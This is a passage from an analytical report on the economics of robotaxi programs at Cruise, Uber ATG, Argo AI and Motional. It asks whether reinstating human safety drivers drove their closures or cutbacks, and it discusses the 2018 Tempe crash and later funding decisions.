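| Spending on property | 197 | 63 | 7 |

Cruise's adjusted loss, the figure people usually quote, fell by $994 million in 2024, or 37%. This overstates the improvement a little, because GM left out $1.1 billion of special charges in 2024 and less than half as much in 2023. About $600 million of the 2024 charges came from shelving the Origin, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel, and most of that was a write-off of money already spent. Another $500 million came from the decision to stop funding the robotaxi program, including expected job cuts and empty offices. With the special charges included, the loss fell by only 12%.

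Quarterly figures allow a closer comparison. From July to September 2023, the last full quarter before the crash, Cruise lost $791 million with its driverless service running. In the same months of 2024, with safety drivers in its cars, it lost $435 million, or 45% less.

GM credits the smaller loss to the restructuring of late 2023, which cut the cost of development. Cruise also had a quarter fewer staff and no commercial service, so the smaller loss doesn't show that safety drivers save money. But the comparison does rule out the explanation that the drivers' wages pushed the loss up until GM could no longer bear it. Even for a fleet of 400 cars, the $76 million to $107 million a year estimated earlier would have been only 4% to 6% of the adjusted loss for 2024. Cruise probably had far fewer cars on the road. If its test fleet was about the size of the one it had parked in November 2023,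 its drivers cost between $13 million and $19 million a year, or about 1% of the loss.

GM's accounts confirm that people were nevertheless Cruise's main expense. These were largely the people developing the technology, and GM does not publish a separate figure for those in the cars. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, makes the best case for taking operating labour seriously. A robotaxi service needs many contract workers to test and manage the cars, deal with damage and help cars that get stuck, and she argues that such costs are part of why backers have withdrawn. That seems right for robotaxis in general. But a company pays for most of that work whether or not it has reinstated safety drivers, and it needs more of it as the driverless service grows.

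Cruise's revenue rose in 2024, when it had no paying riders, because most of what GM reports as Cruise revenue was interest. Even in 2023, fares must have been a small part of Cruise's $102 million in revenue. GM had once planned for Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, had spoken of $50 billion as part of a plan to double GM's revenue by 2030. The pause cost Cruise very little existing income, but it delayed the growth GM had planned for while GM continued to fund the company.

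### GM's reasons for stopping

On 10 December 2024 GM announced in *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi work. The company cited the time and resources needed to scale the business and an increasingly competitive market. It planned to combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on cars for private buyers, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

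Paul Jacobson, GM's chief financial officer, told investors on a call that day that GM had spent a year reviewing its strategy and talking to possible outside investors. He said none of the options suited its shareholders, mainly because a robotaxi business would need much more time and money on top of the $10 billion already spent. S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*, which quotes the call at length, puts GM's spending at the time at about $2 billion a year, and at that rate five more years would have cost as much as the previous eight.

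Cruise was also about to run out of money. GM had given it $850 million in June 2024, enough to last into the first quarter of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. At the third quarter's rate of loss, that sum would cover about six months. In late October GM still told investors it expected Cruise to return to commercial driverless service, but gave no date. Seven weeks later GM had to either make another large payment or stop funding Cruise.

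That timing fits poorly with the theory that safety drivers ended the program. GM added money a month after Cruise put the drivers back in May. It stopped funding Cruise when the drivers had begun to leave the driver's seat and their cost, already small, might soon have fallen. The next stage, buying cars, opening cities and hiring the staff to run them, would have been expensive. Cruise had spent only $7 million on property in 2024, against $197 million two years before, so a serious relaunch would have required a large increase in spending. GM's stated reason, the cost of scaling the business, fits the date of the decision better than any explanation based on wages.

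Other pressures were real, and they differ in how much they explain.

Lost time probably did the most harm. Cruise was out of commercial service for more than 13 months and, at $2 billion a year, spent over $2 billion in that time. A year of delay cost about 26 times as much as a year of safety drivers for 400 cars. The drivers added to the delay only because supervised testing takes time, and Cruise could not responsibly have skipped that testing. Cruise arguably put its drivers back too late, since keeping its supervised fleet going in November 2023 would have reduced the time its cars needed to spend off public roads or being driven by hand.

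GM's other public reason was competition. Mathews was sceptical, pointing out that Cruise had only one major competitor, Waymo, but Waymo alone was a serious threat. By December 2024 it was operating in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco and had announced Miami, Austin and Atlanta, and Tesla was planning to start in 2026. Cruise had been the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, but after a year away it would have had to win customers back from Waymo there. Waymo's growth reduced Cruise's chance of success, the value of that success or both. The delay gave Waymo its lead, so the effects of delay and competition are hard to separate.

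Permit problems explain much less of the program's end. The California suspension stopped the San Francisco service, but it never applied in Texas or Arizona, where Cruise did its testing in 2024, and by December Cruise was planning to test in California again. The fines at issue were tiny, and Cruise had offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle its case. Losing the permit hurt Cruise because it started the long pause and because the people Cruise needed to persuade stopped trusting it.

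GM could have kept funding Cruise. It reported adjusted earnings of $14.9 billion for 2024, even after Cruise's loss reduced them by about a tenth. But it was also cutting back elsewhere. Jacobson compared leaving robotaxis to GM's recent decisions to sell its share of a battery plant in Michigan and to restructure its business in China, where it took more than $4 billion in charges that year. Investors seemed to approve. GM, worth about $57 billion, saw its shares rise 2.7% after the announcement, a gain of about $1.5 billion, or a little over a year of the expected savings.

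Transport Topics reported that outside investors showed some interest in Cruise, but GM decided that developing the business would still cost more than it wanted to spend. Perhaps investors offered too little, or wanted GM to keep paying a large share. Neither side has published the terms. No participant in the talks has reported that the safety drivers in Cruise's cars put investors off. If they did, reinstatement would have helped end the program in a way that the wage bill doesn't show.

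The return of human drivers probably also added little to GM's own doubts. Its board had seen driverless cars carry paying riders through San Francisco in 2023, then people driving around Phoenix to make maps in 2024, and may well have concluded that success was further off than it had thought. But the crash, the suspension and the departure of nearly the whole executive team had already given it plenty of reasons to think so.

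### Objections to the decision

Vogt, who had left a year earlier, responded on X the same day by calling GM "a bunch of dummies". He was probably objecting that GM had paid for eight years of development and for the repairs after the crash, then gave up just as the cars were approaching driverless service again. The $10 billion was already spent, so what mattered was the remaining cost. If most of the hard engineering was done, that last round of spending could have had the best potential return of the whole project.

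Richard Bishop, a consultant who follows the industry, partly agreed. He told Mathews that Cruise would have been very capable of building a large fleet and earning revenue, but that a profit large enough to matter to GM was "way out there with a lot of uncertainty". In his view, the technology could work, and the obstacle was how long GM would have to wait for its money. A carmaker might sensibly refuse to wait that long, even if a company like Alphabet would.

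Waymo's later growth somewhat supports Vogt's side, because it shows that the market GM left was real. But Waymo was the leader, with uninterrupted service and a richer owner. Cruise was restarting from test drives in Houston, and GM would have had to spend billions to find out whether it could grow the same way.

### Self-driving cars without a paid driver

GM kept developing automated driving. It already sold Super Cruise, which steers on mapped highways while the driver watches the road, on more than 20 models. Owners were using it for over 10 million miles a month. In January 2025, GM expected Super Cruise to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years, according to Fortune (2025). In October 2025, GM announced that it would let drivers take their eyes off the road as well as their hands off the wheel in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ.

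David Richardson, who ran GM's software engineering, called the change of plan a "smart pivot". One advantage is that GM no longer needs to remove a paid driver to make money, because with Super Cruise the customer watches the road for free. GM can add automation gradually, and if a feature proves unsafe, it can ask owners to watch the road again instead of hiring drivers. Owners may resent losing something they paid for, and a recall has its own costs, but GM would not have to close a taxi service and wait a year to reopen it.

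## Uber ATG: from two operators to one, back to two, then a sale

Uber ATG's test cars always carried at least one operator. ATG used two per car until the autumn of 2017, one from then until its fatal crash in March 2018, and two again from that December until Uber agreed to sell the unit two years later.

### What the second operator did

ATG trained its operators for two jobs, pilot and co-pilot. The pilot sat in the driver's seat with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, ready to take control if the car ran a red light or left its lane. The co-pilot used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual for the engineers, and also called out road signs and talked to the operations base. This description comes from the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated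 the crash.

In September and October 2017, ATG merged the two jobs. It had fitted the cars with a tablet on which a pilot could log an event in one or two taps, and it told investigators that one person could now do both jobs. It also said the change allowed it to run more test cars, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

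By Uber's account, the second operator was there to take notes, and a better screen made that job unnecessary. The NTSB thought the co-pilot had also been a safeguard who might spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the pilot to watch the road. Brad Templeton, who had advised ATG, made a similar point in *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*. He wrote that almost every developer had settled on two people because a car has two front seats, and that the passenger mostly watches the software but also keeps the driver on task. Cruise was still using two people in its test cars in late 2019, according to Fortune (2019).

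Nobody has shown that Uber cut from two operators to one to save wages, though running more cars with the same staff has much the same effect. At the $32.50 an hour used earlier, a second operator in each of ATG's 40 cars in Tempe, Arizona, for 16 hours a day would have cost about $7.6 million a year. By comparison, ATG and some smaller programs spent $457 million on research and development in 2018.

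ATG also doesn't seem to have been short of people in Tempe. At the time of the crash, it had 254 operators for those 40 cars. If each worked 40 hours a week, they could in theory have staffed every car with two people for 16 hours a day, with 1,200 hours a week left for breaks and briefings. The operator in the crash had logged 234 hours at the wheel since finishing her training in late July 2017. That is about seven hours a week in a full-time job, though she probably spent some of the early weeks as a co-pilot. ATG may have been hiring ahead for a larger fleet, or many of the cars may have been in the workshop. Either way, it could have put co-pilots back in its Tempe cars with little new hiring.

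### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, when an ATG Volvo hit her at 39 miles per hour. She died at the scene.

The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 350 feet away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, discarding her earlier positions each time. Without those positions, it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. ATG also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

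The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, to avoid braking violently for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still avoid the crash completely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. In Volvo's 20 simulations, its own emergency braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. ATG had disabled that system during automated driving, partly because ATG's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies.

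That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

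It also found that ATG should have foreseen this. Operators watch an automated system less closely as it becomes more reliable, a problem researchers call automation complacency. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the operator had driven it 73 times. A camera in the car faced her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, even though it usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

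Those checks depended on operators reporting one another. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes how Uber encouraged such reports, but once ATG cut the co-pilots, nobody else was in the car to see a violation. Nobody had ever reported this operator, and investigators found no sign that ATG had looked at her videos before the crash.

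The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had given the remaining one more to do, eliminated a safeguard and made ATG's weak supervision more harmful. ATG had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the crash the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

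It seems likely that a co-pilot would have prevented Herzberg's death, although the NTSB did not make that finding. Few people would stream television for 39 minutes beside a colleague who was supposed to report them. The co-pilot was less likely to have spotted Herzberg in time, because part of the job was to look at a laptop.

### Deadlines and an ignored warning

The evidence that ATG was under pressure comes from the press, mainly a *New York Times* investigation published within a week of the crash. None of the NTSB's findings concerns launch dates or cost targets.

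According to that reporting, Uber planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, and some employees had objected to the cut from two operators to one (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). Autofile (2018) repeats the newspaper's account of "mounting pressure" to launch a driverless service by then. Business Insider reported that employees were also anxious about a test ride planned for April with Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive. They had reason to worry, since he had reportedly considered closing the self-driving project (Jalopnik, *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*).

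Nine months before the planned launch, the cars were far from ready. ATG was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions by the operator, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. The figures are hard to compare because companies drive on different roads and count interventions differently. Tracking them can also lead an operator to wait too long before taking over, and Templeton notes that Uber acknowledged in its later safety plan that bad metrics can reward the wrong behaviour. Still, a car that needed help every 13 miles would have needed it on most laps of the 11.2-mile Tempe route.

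If these reports are right, ATG gave up a safeguard while rushing towards a deadline it was unlikely to meet. That would be evidence that pressure to show progress can lead a company to remove operators from its cars too early. But no published document connects the staffing decision to the deadline. More test cars would have helped ATG meet it, though most developers want more test cars with or without a deadline.

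Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operations, warned the head of the unit and other executives and lawyers in an 890-word email, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). The Information later published the email. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", and that when one drove onto a Pittsburgh sidewalk, managers "essentially ignored" the incident for days (The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says*). He said that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that ATG should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles".

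He recommended that ATG cut its fleet by up to 85%, stop testing after every accident and review even minor incidents immediately, as MyJoyOnline reports. He also wanted a co-driver back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

Miller's count of accidents doesn't match ATG's records, which showed 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the test car. Miller's figure implies about 14 in February alone, though he may have included scrapes that happened while people were driving. His email is therefore weak evidence of how often the software failed, but good evidence that a manager responsible for testing thought one operator was too few and told his superiors.

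Miller's warning is less useful than the employees' objections in the autumn for judging whether cost made Uber slow to step back, because executives had only a few days to act on it. If the reporting is accurate, ATG ran its cars with one operator for about five months after hearing the employees' objections. Wages can hardly explain this, given how many operators ATG already employed in Tempe, but the launch schedule might. An 85% smaller fleet would have made a launch in December 2018 practically impossible, and a manager who agreed with Miller would have had to say so to a chief executive who had already thought about closing the unit.

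### Two cars on a one-mile loop

ATG stopped its automated testing everywhere the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. In May, it closed the Tempe operation and dismissed the staff there. It laid off about 100 operators in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and replaced them with about 55 mission specialists, according to Route Fifty (2018). ATG doubled the number of people per car but cut its total number of operators from roughly 350 to 55.

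In July 2018 Uber's cars returned to Pittsburgh's streets with people driving them. Engadget reported in *Uber resumes self-driving car tests, but only in manual mode* (2018) that a second specialist sat in the passenger seat and recorded "notable events". This was close to the old co-pilot's job. Automated testing resumed on 20 December with two cars, each carrying two specialists, on a one-mile loop near ATG's headquarters. Billington gives the speed limit as 25 miles per hour. The cars carried no passengers and went out only in daylight and on dry roads (Sherman, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing*).

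ATG could legally have used one person per car. Pennsylvania's guidance called for a second person only on roads with speed limits above 25 miles per hour, and even there a company with a stronger training plan could apply to use just one. ATG chose two, and Templeton read ATG's safety plan as an admission that going down to one had been a mistake. The specialist in the passenger seat still logged events but now also had to watch the road and the automated system as a backup to the driver.

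Templeton had a reservation about the new cameras, which sounded an alert and notified a remote team when a driver looked away. He argued that nobody can concentrate without a break and that operators who fear constant surveillance may look for ways around it. He suggested letting the driver take short "eye breaks" at safe moments while the other specialist kept watch, which requires two people.

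Uber (2020) told Congress that its specialists could spend no more than four hours a day behind the wheel, and no more than two without a break or a change of seats. It also wanted them to spend about half their working time outside the car. At that ratio, a two-person crew would cost four hours of wages for every hour of testing, or $130 at the earlier rate. ATG was doing so little testing that this hourly cost hardly mattered. Paying all 55 specialists full time would have cost about $3.6 million a year.

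The small loop restricted ATG far more than the second specialist did. Miller's figures of one damaged car every two days and one every 15,000 miles imply that the fleet had been covering about 7,500 miles a day before the crash. Two cars averaging 15 miles per hour for eight hours would cover 240 miles a day. ATG could do much of its development in simulation and on test tracks, but in November 2019, 11 months after the restart, its automated cars were still confined to the one-mile loop. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* later listed Uber's cars as back on the road in Pittsburgh, Dallas, Washington and Toronto, but in Dallas and Washington people initially drove them to collect mapping data.

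ATG's patience allowed it to rebuild its safety organisation. The NTSB rated its response to the crash recommendation "Exceeds Recommended Action", a grade it had given to only five other highway recommendations since 2010. These details come from an interview with Sumwalt published by Aurora, which had bought ATG and had an interest in its reputation, but the NTSB itself gave the rating. In 2019 ATG had expected to need until 2024 to put the whole safety system in place, but Uber sold the unit long before then.

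### What Uber spent on ATG

Uber's filings group ATG with some smaller technology programs, so the figures slightly overstate ATG's costs. The figures for 2016 to 2018 are research and development spending from the prospectus for Uber's 2019 share offering. The figures for 2019 and 2020 are adjusted losses from Uber's annual reports, a somewhat different measure.

| Year | ATG and related programs | Operators per car in automated tests |
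|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $230 million | Two |
| 2017 | $384 million | Two, then one from the autumn |
| 2018 | $457 million | One until 18 March, two from 20 December |
| 2019 | $499 million | Two |
| 2020 | $461 million | Two |

ATG's costs rose most in 2017, the year it cut the second operator. After the second operator returned, the unit still cost around half a billion dollars a year, and the specialists' pay was less than 1% of that.

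In April 2019, four months after the restart, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in ATG at a valuation of $7.25 billion. They knew about the crash and could see that the cars were driving a one-mile loop with two people in each. The money was enough to cover about two years of ATG's spending at its current rate, and it let Uber go public that May without funding the unit alone.

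Uber lost $8.5 billion in 2019, much of it from share awards to staff triggered by its stock-market listing. On Uber's preferred adjusted measure, it lost $2.7 billion, and ATG accounted for 18% of that. After the pandemic arrived, ride bookings in the second quarter of 2020 fell by about 75% from a year earlier, and in May Uber cut some 6,700 jobs, about a quarter of its workforce. It was also promising investors an adjusted profit by the end of 2021, which would be considerably easier to achieve without ATG.

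On 7 December 2020 Uber announced that Aurora, then a self-driving start-up and now an operator of driverless trucks, would acquire ATG. Uber would also invest $400 million in Aurora and receive a stake of about 26%, and Khosrowshahi would join Aurora's board. The deal valued ATG at around $4 billion, according to press reports, some 45% less than in 2019. Uber's investment was less than one year of ATG's costs, and the deal freed it from funding the unit in later years while giving it a share of any eventual success.

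### Why Uber sold

The second operator's wages don't explain the sale, because cutting them would barely have reduced ATG's costs. Even at twice the assumed rate, all 55 mission specialists would have cost about $7 million a year, roughly what Uber lost each day in 2019 on its adjusted measure.

Slow development better explains the sale. ATG was behind Waymo before the crash, spent nine months without automated road tests, and then resumed only a fraction of its former driving. Each year of delay cost about $500 million and brought a robotaxi service no closer. The second operator was part of the same cautious restart, but driving the same loop with one specialist per car would have taken just as long. The delay came from the crash, weaknesses in the software and ATG's decision to rebuild its safety organisation before driving much.

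Legal costs were large, but the largest known claims against Uber itself were resolved before the sale. Waymo had accused Uber of stealing its technology through Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo executive whom Uber fired in 2017. Uber settled in February 2018, a month before the crash, for shares worth about $245 million, roughly half a year of ATG's spending. It reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

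Uber's company-wide losses best fit the timing of the sale. Morris wrote in 2018 that many observers thought Uber's future depended on self-driving cars because they would eliminate driver pay. That was a reason to offer robotaxis on Uber's app, but Uber didn't have to build them itself. In 2020 the company needed cash and had promised a profit, and a stake in Aurora gave it a chance of getting robotaxis without the yearly cost of developing them. It has since taken the same approach with Nuro and Motional.

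The order of events also weakens the case that the second operator's return led directly to the sale. Khosrowshahi had reportedly thought about closing ATG while its cars still carried one operator. In the two years after ATG went back to two, outside investors put in $1 billion, Uber went public, and a pandemic wiped out most of its ride business for a time. Having two people in every car may still have contributed indirectly by reminding Uber's board how far ATG was from a driverless service, though the one-mile loop would have done that anyway.

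Cutting the second operator may have cost Uber much more than bringing one back. At the earlier wage rate, the cut would have saved ATG about $3 million in Tempe over the five months before the crash. If a second operator would have prevented the crash, the cut led to Herzberg's death and to nine months without automated road tests, during which ATG spent roughly $340 million.

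## Argo AI and Motional: owners cut funding without drivers being put back

Argo AI and Motional each lost a major backer without having put safety drivers back into a driverless service. Argo closed in October 2022, five months after it started taking drivers out of its cars. Motional shrank in 2024 but survived.

### Argo's five driverless months

Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo in late 2016. Salesky had helped start the Google project that became Waymo, and Rander had worked on self-driving cars at Uber. Ford invested in 2017. Volkswagen completed its deal in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and a self-driving unit worth $1.6 billion, according to *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022).

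In May 2022 Argo removed the safety drivers from some of its cars in Miami and Austin, but only Argo employees could ride in them. Members of the public rode in Argo cars with safety drivers through the ride-hailing company Lyft, which announced a service in Austin that September. Jost writes in *Argo AI's two biggest investors pull the plug* that from the outside Argo seemed to be moving towards a commercial business. It was also working with Walmart on deliveries and had just launched a set of products for ride-hailing and delivery companies.

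The one earlier sign of trouble came in July, when Argo laid off 150 people and closed its Washington operation, where it had been testing grocery deliveries for Walmart. Argo called these "prudent adjustments" to its business plan (Wessling, 2022, *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown*). On 26 October it announced that the whole company was closing.

Removing the drivers can't have saved Argo much by then. At the $32.50 an hour used earlier, taking drivers out of ten cars for eight hours a day would have saved less than $1 million a year, and the company had about 2,000 employees.

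### Why Ford and Volkswagen stopped paying

Smart Cities Dive reported that when Ford first invested in Argo AI, it expected to bring Level 4 technology, which needs no driver, to market by 2021. In October 2022 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that companies had put more than $100 billion into the idea and that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". He thought the technology still needed breakthroughs in cheap and reliable sensors, software that could run on a modest computer, and neural networks that could drive more safely than a person in a complicated city.

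Farley also said Argo would need billions more. John Lawler, Ford's chief financial officer, said the company would wait more than five years for a return.

A wait that long matters a great deal to an owner. The rule given earlier, that an owner should continue if p × V > C, ignored interest. Including it gives

p × V / (1 + r)^T > C

where r is the yearly return the owner could earn on other projects and T is the number of years before the program pays off. With the earlier figures of $30 billion for V and $5 billion for C, the owner needed a 16.7% chance of success. If the payoff is five years away and the owner could earn 15% a year elsewhere, the required chance doubles to 33.5%. Adding three years of safety drivers for 400 cars raises it only to 35%. (This treats all the spending as due at once, which exaggerates the effect somewhat.) Ford's own figures for Argo were surely different,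 but a five-year wait would outweigh drivers' wages under almost any reasonable assumptions.

Ford wrote down its investment in Argo by $2.7 billion, which turned what would have been a quarterly profit into a net loss of $827 million. Ford had spent most of that money in earlier years, so the write-down doesn't show how much it saved by leaving.

Argo could have survived with new investors, but Ford said it had looked for some and found none. Eighteen months earlier Argo had been considering a stock-market listing, but by the autumn of 2022 market conditions had worsened. Aurora's shares had fallen by about 80% that year, and Intel had just listed its Mobileye driving unit at less than half the $50 billion valuation it had reportedly hoped for. Investors were lowering their valuations of self-driving companies in general, regardless of what each company was doing with its safety drivers.

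Volkswagen left because Ford did, according to people Naughton and Raymunt describe as familiar with the matter. Publicly, Volkswagen said it was consolidating its development partnerships. "Focus and speed count," said Oliver Blume, its chief executive. Volkswagen still planned to offer robotaxi rides in Hamburg in 2025 with a different partner, and earlier that month it had announced a €2.4 billion deal to invest in the Chinese company Horizon Robotics.

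Jost suggests that Argo also closed because it had no owner as rich as Waymo's, it hadn't moved into trucking as Aurora had, and its two carmakers may not have wanted to share technology that could set their brands apart. This is informed speculation. Naughton and Raymunt report that the two chief executives who had agreed to share Argo, Jim Hackett at Ford and Herbert Diess at Volkswagen, had both left by the time it closed, which gives the last point a little support.

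Ford moved its money to driver assistance, as GM did two years later. More than 83,000 owners had signed up for Ford's hands-free highway systems and driven 21 million miles with them in just over a year. Ford also planned to hire several hundred of Argo's engineers to improve such systems, which would preserve part of its investment.

None of the reasons the two carmakers gave had to do with safety drivers. If drivers' wages had been the problem, Argo had just begun to solve it by running cars without them. Ford's executives seem to have treated the driverless cars in Miami and Austin as weak evidence that Argo could become the large, profitable business they wanted. A few cars carrying employees could show that the software worked on certain streets, but not that sensors would become cheap or that Argo could enter a new city without years of engineering.

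The same reasoning may apply when drivers return, although reinstatement often follows a crash, which does tell an owner something new.

### Motional's supervised service

Aptiv began carrying paying Lyft passengers in Las Vegas in 2018. Two years later, Aptiv and Hyundai formed Motional, which took over the service. Uber riders could also use the service from 2022. The cars drove mostly around the casino resorts, and every paid ride had a safety driver, according to Transport Topics' *Motional Halts Las Vegas Commercial Self-Driving Operations*.

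Motional ran its driverless tests separately, and in 2023 it extended them to the Hyundai Ioniq 5, the model it uses now. The tests were meant to lead to paid driverless rides. When the Uber service opened, Motional was aiming to launch these in 2023, but it postponed the launch to 2024 and then, with the pause, to 2026.

In early 2024, Aptiv decided to stop funding Motional and to cut its share of the common stock from 50% to 15%. It would sell an 11% stake to Hyundai and exchange up to another 21% for preferred shares, according to KED Global's *Hyundai's JV Motional delays robotaxi commercialization, cuts jobs* (2024). Motional had not reinstated safety drivers at that point, but it was losing money and its driverless service was already late.

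Hyundai agreed to spend $923 million, of which $475 million was new money for Motional and $448 million went to Aptiv for its shares. Press reports often describe the whole amount as a rescue. The share price valued Motional at about $4.1 billion, roughly what its two founders had put in. But Hyundai was buying from its own partner and already wanted the company to continue, so the price is weak evidence of what an outside investor would have paid.

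KED Global puts Hyundai's stake after these deals at 66.8%, while Quartz puts it at about 85%. Both figures could be right if Aptiv exchanged the full 21%, because Hyundai's 66.8% of the whole company would then be about 85% of the remaining common shares.

### What the pause saved

About a week after Hyundai agreed to pay, Motional paused its rides with Uber and Lyft. It laid off about 550 people, or 40% of its staff, including 129 of the more than 350 it had employed in southern Nevada. The company told a Las Vegas newspaper that it would start again "once the unit economics are more favorable", meaning when the income from each car came closer to the cost of running it. Karl Iagnemma, then its chief executive, wrote that deploying driverless cars on a large scale "remains a goal for the future, not the present".

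A supervised robotaxi service that charges ordinary taxi fares loses money on every ride, so stopping it saves money. Motional didn't publish how much it saved, but the amount can be roughly estimated.

The service brought in very little. At $10 a ride, its roughly 100,000 rides since 2018 would have earned about $1 million in six years, before Uber and Lyft took their share. Waymo now gives that many rides in less than two days. Driver wages were larger. If all 129 people laid off in southern Nevada had been full-time safety drivers, their wages would have come to $8.4 million a year at the earlier rate. Some of them surely did other work, and Motional still needed drivers for continued testing in Las Vegas, so it probably saved less than that on drivers, unless it also let contractors go.

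The other layoffs saved far more. If each employee cost Motional $250,000 a year, including a share of computing and vehicles, cutting 550 people would save about $138 million a year, and Hyundai's $475 million would last almost 28 months instead of under 17. The safety drivers would account for at most 6% of the saving. The $250,000 figure is a guess, but a plausible one for a company made up largely of engineers.

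Pausing the rides probably helped more by freeing engineers' time. Engineers running a public service have to deal with hotel pickup points, app problems and passengers' complaints, and they can't easily replace the software while the cars are carrying customers. Motional later told TechCrunch that it had chosen "to slow down in the near term so that we could speed up" (*Motional puts AI at center of robotaxi reboot*).

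According to CFi.CN's *Motional AI加持现代制造 加速Robotaxi规模化* (2026), a Chinese financial news item, Motional shelved its planned 2023 driverless launch because the technology was safe enough to run but too expensive to expand at a profit. If that is right, the safety driver was only one of the costs Motional had to cut. The formula for a driver's wages leaves out the others, such as sensors, onboard computers and the engineering needed for each new city.

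### The software Motional paid for instead

Motional spent Hyundai's money rebuilding its driving software. Laura Major, who succeeded Iagnemma, described the work in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* (Major, 2025).

The older kind of system uses many small machine-learning models, each trained for one task. Any one of them is fairly quick to build, but when the company enters a new city, engineers have to collect data for every model, retrain it, test it and fix its failures on unusual cases. A company can end up with a separate team for each model.

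Some newer companies use a single end-to-end model that turns sensor data directly into driving. This is cheaper to maintain, but Major argues that engineers can't see enough of the model's inner workings to correct rare mistakes. She thinks the approach can get 80% to 90% of the way, perhaps 95%, which is "not good enough to remove a driver".

Motional chose an approach in between, using a few large models that learn from all its driving data, with separate safety checks around them. The company expects this to make new cities cheaper to enter. Major has an interest in presenting the pause as productive, and the real test would be opening a paid driverless service in a second city, which Motional has not yet done.

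The plan matched what investors wanted in spring 2024, when self-driving companies could raise money, at least if they used a newer method. Quartz noted that Wayve, a British company that also builds its driving software around large AI models, raised $1.05 billion the same week Motional announced its layoffs.

### Back in Las Vegas, with drivers and then without

By July 2025 Motional was testing in Las Vegas with and without safety drivers. Late that year it started a supervised taxi service for its employees, and on 13 March 2026 it resumed public rides through Uber.

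| Period | Paid rides in Las Vegas | In the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to May 2024 | Lyft, and Uber from 2022 | Safety driver |
| May 2024 to March 2026 | None | – |
| 13 March to 1 December 2026 | Uber | Safety driver |
| From 2 December 2026 | Uber | Nobody |

Motional's paid service had never been driverless, so the March launch did not reinstate safety drivers. *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas* (Major, 2026) describes the launch as a "supervised service phase" for collecting customers' feedback.

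The phase lasted less than nine months. On 2 December 2026, Motional began giving paid rides with nobody at the wheel, four weeks before its third deadline for a driverless service. The cars run from noon to 10 p.m. and cover the Strip, downtown and several shopping districts. Rides cost the same as an ordinary Uber.

Motional's driverless service has only a handful of cars, according to Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. If that means five cars running ten hours a day, removing the drivers saves about $600,000 a year, which makes almost no difference to Motional's finances. A company spokesperson told Dnistran that Motional wanted hundreds of cars in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of the year, but that total includes test cars. CFi.CN reports that Motional doesn't plan a large commercial fleet until a cheaper generation of vehicle is ready, and that its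 chief executive still thinks nobody in the industry has worked out how to expand profitably. Farley said much the same about the industry when Ford closed Argo.

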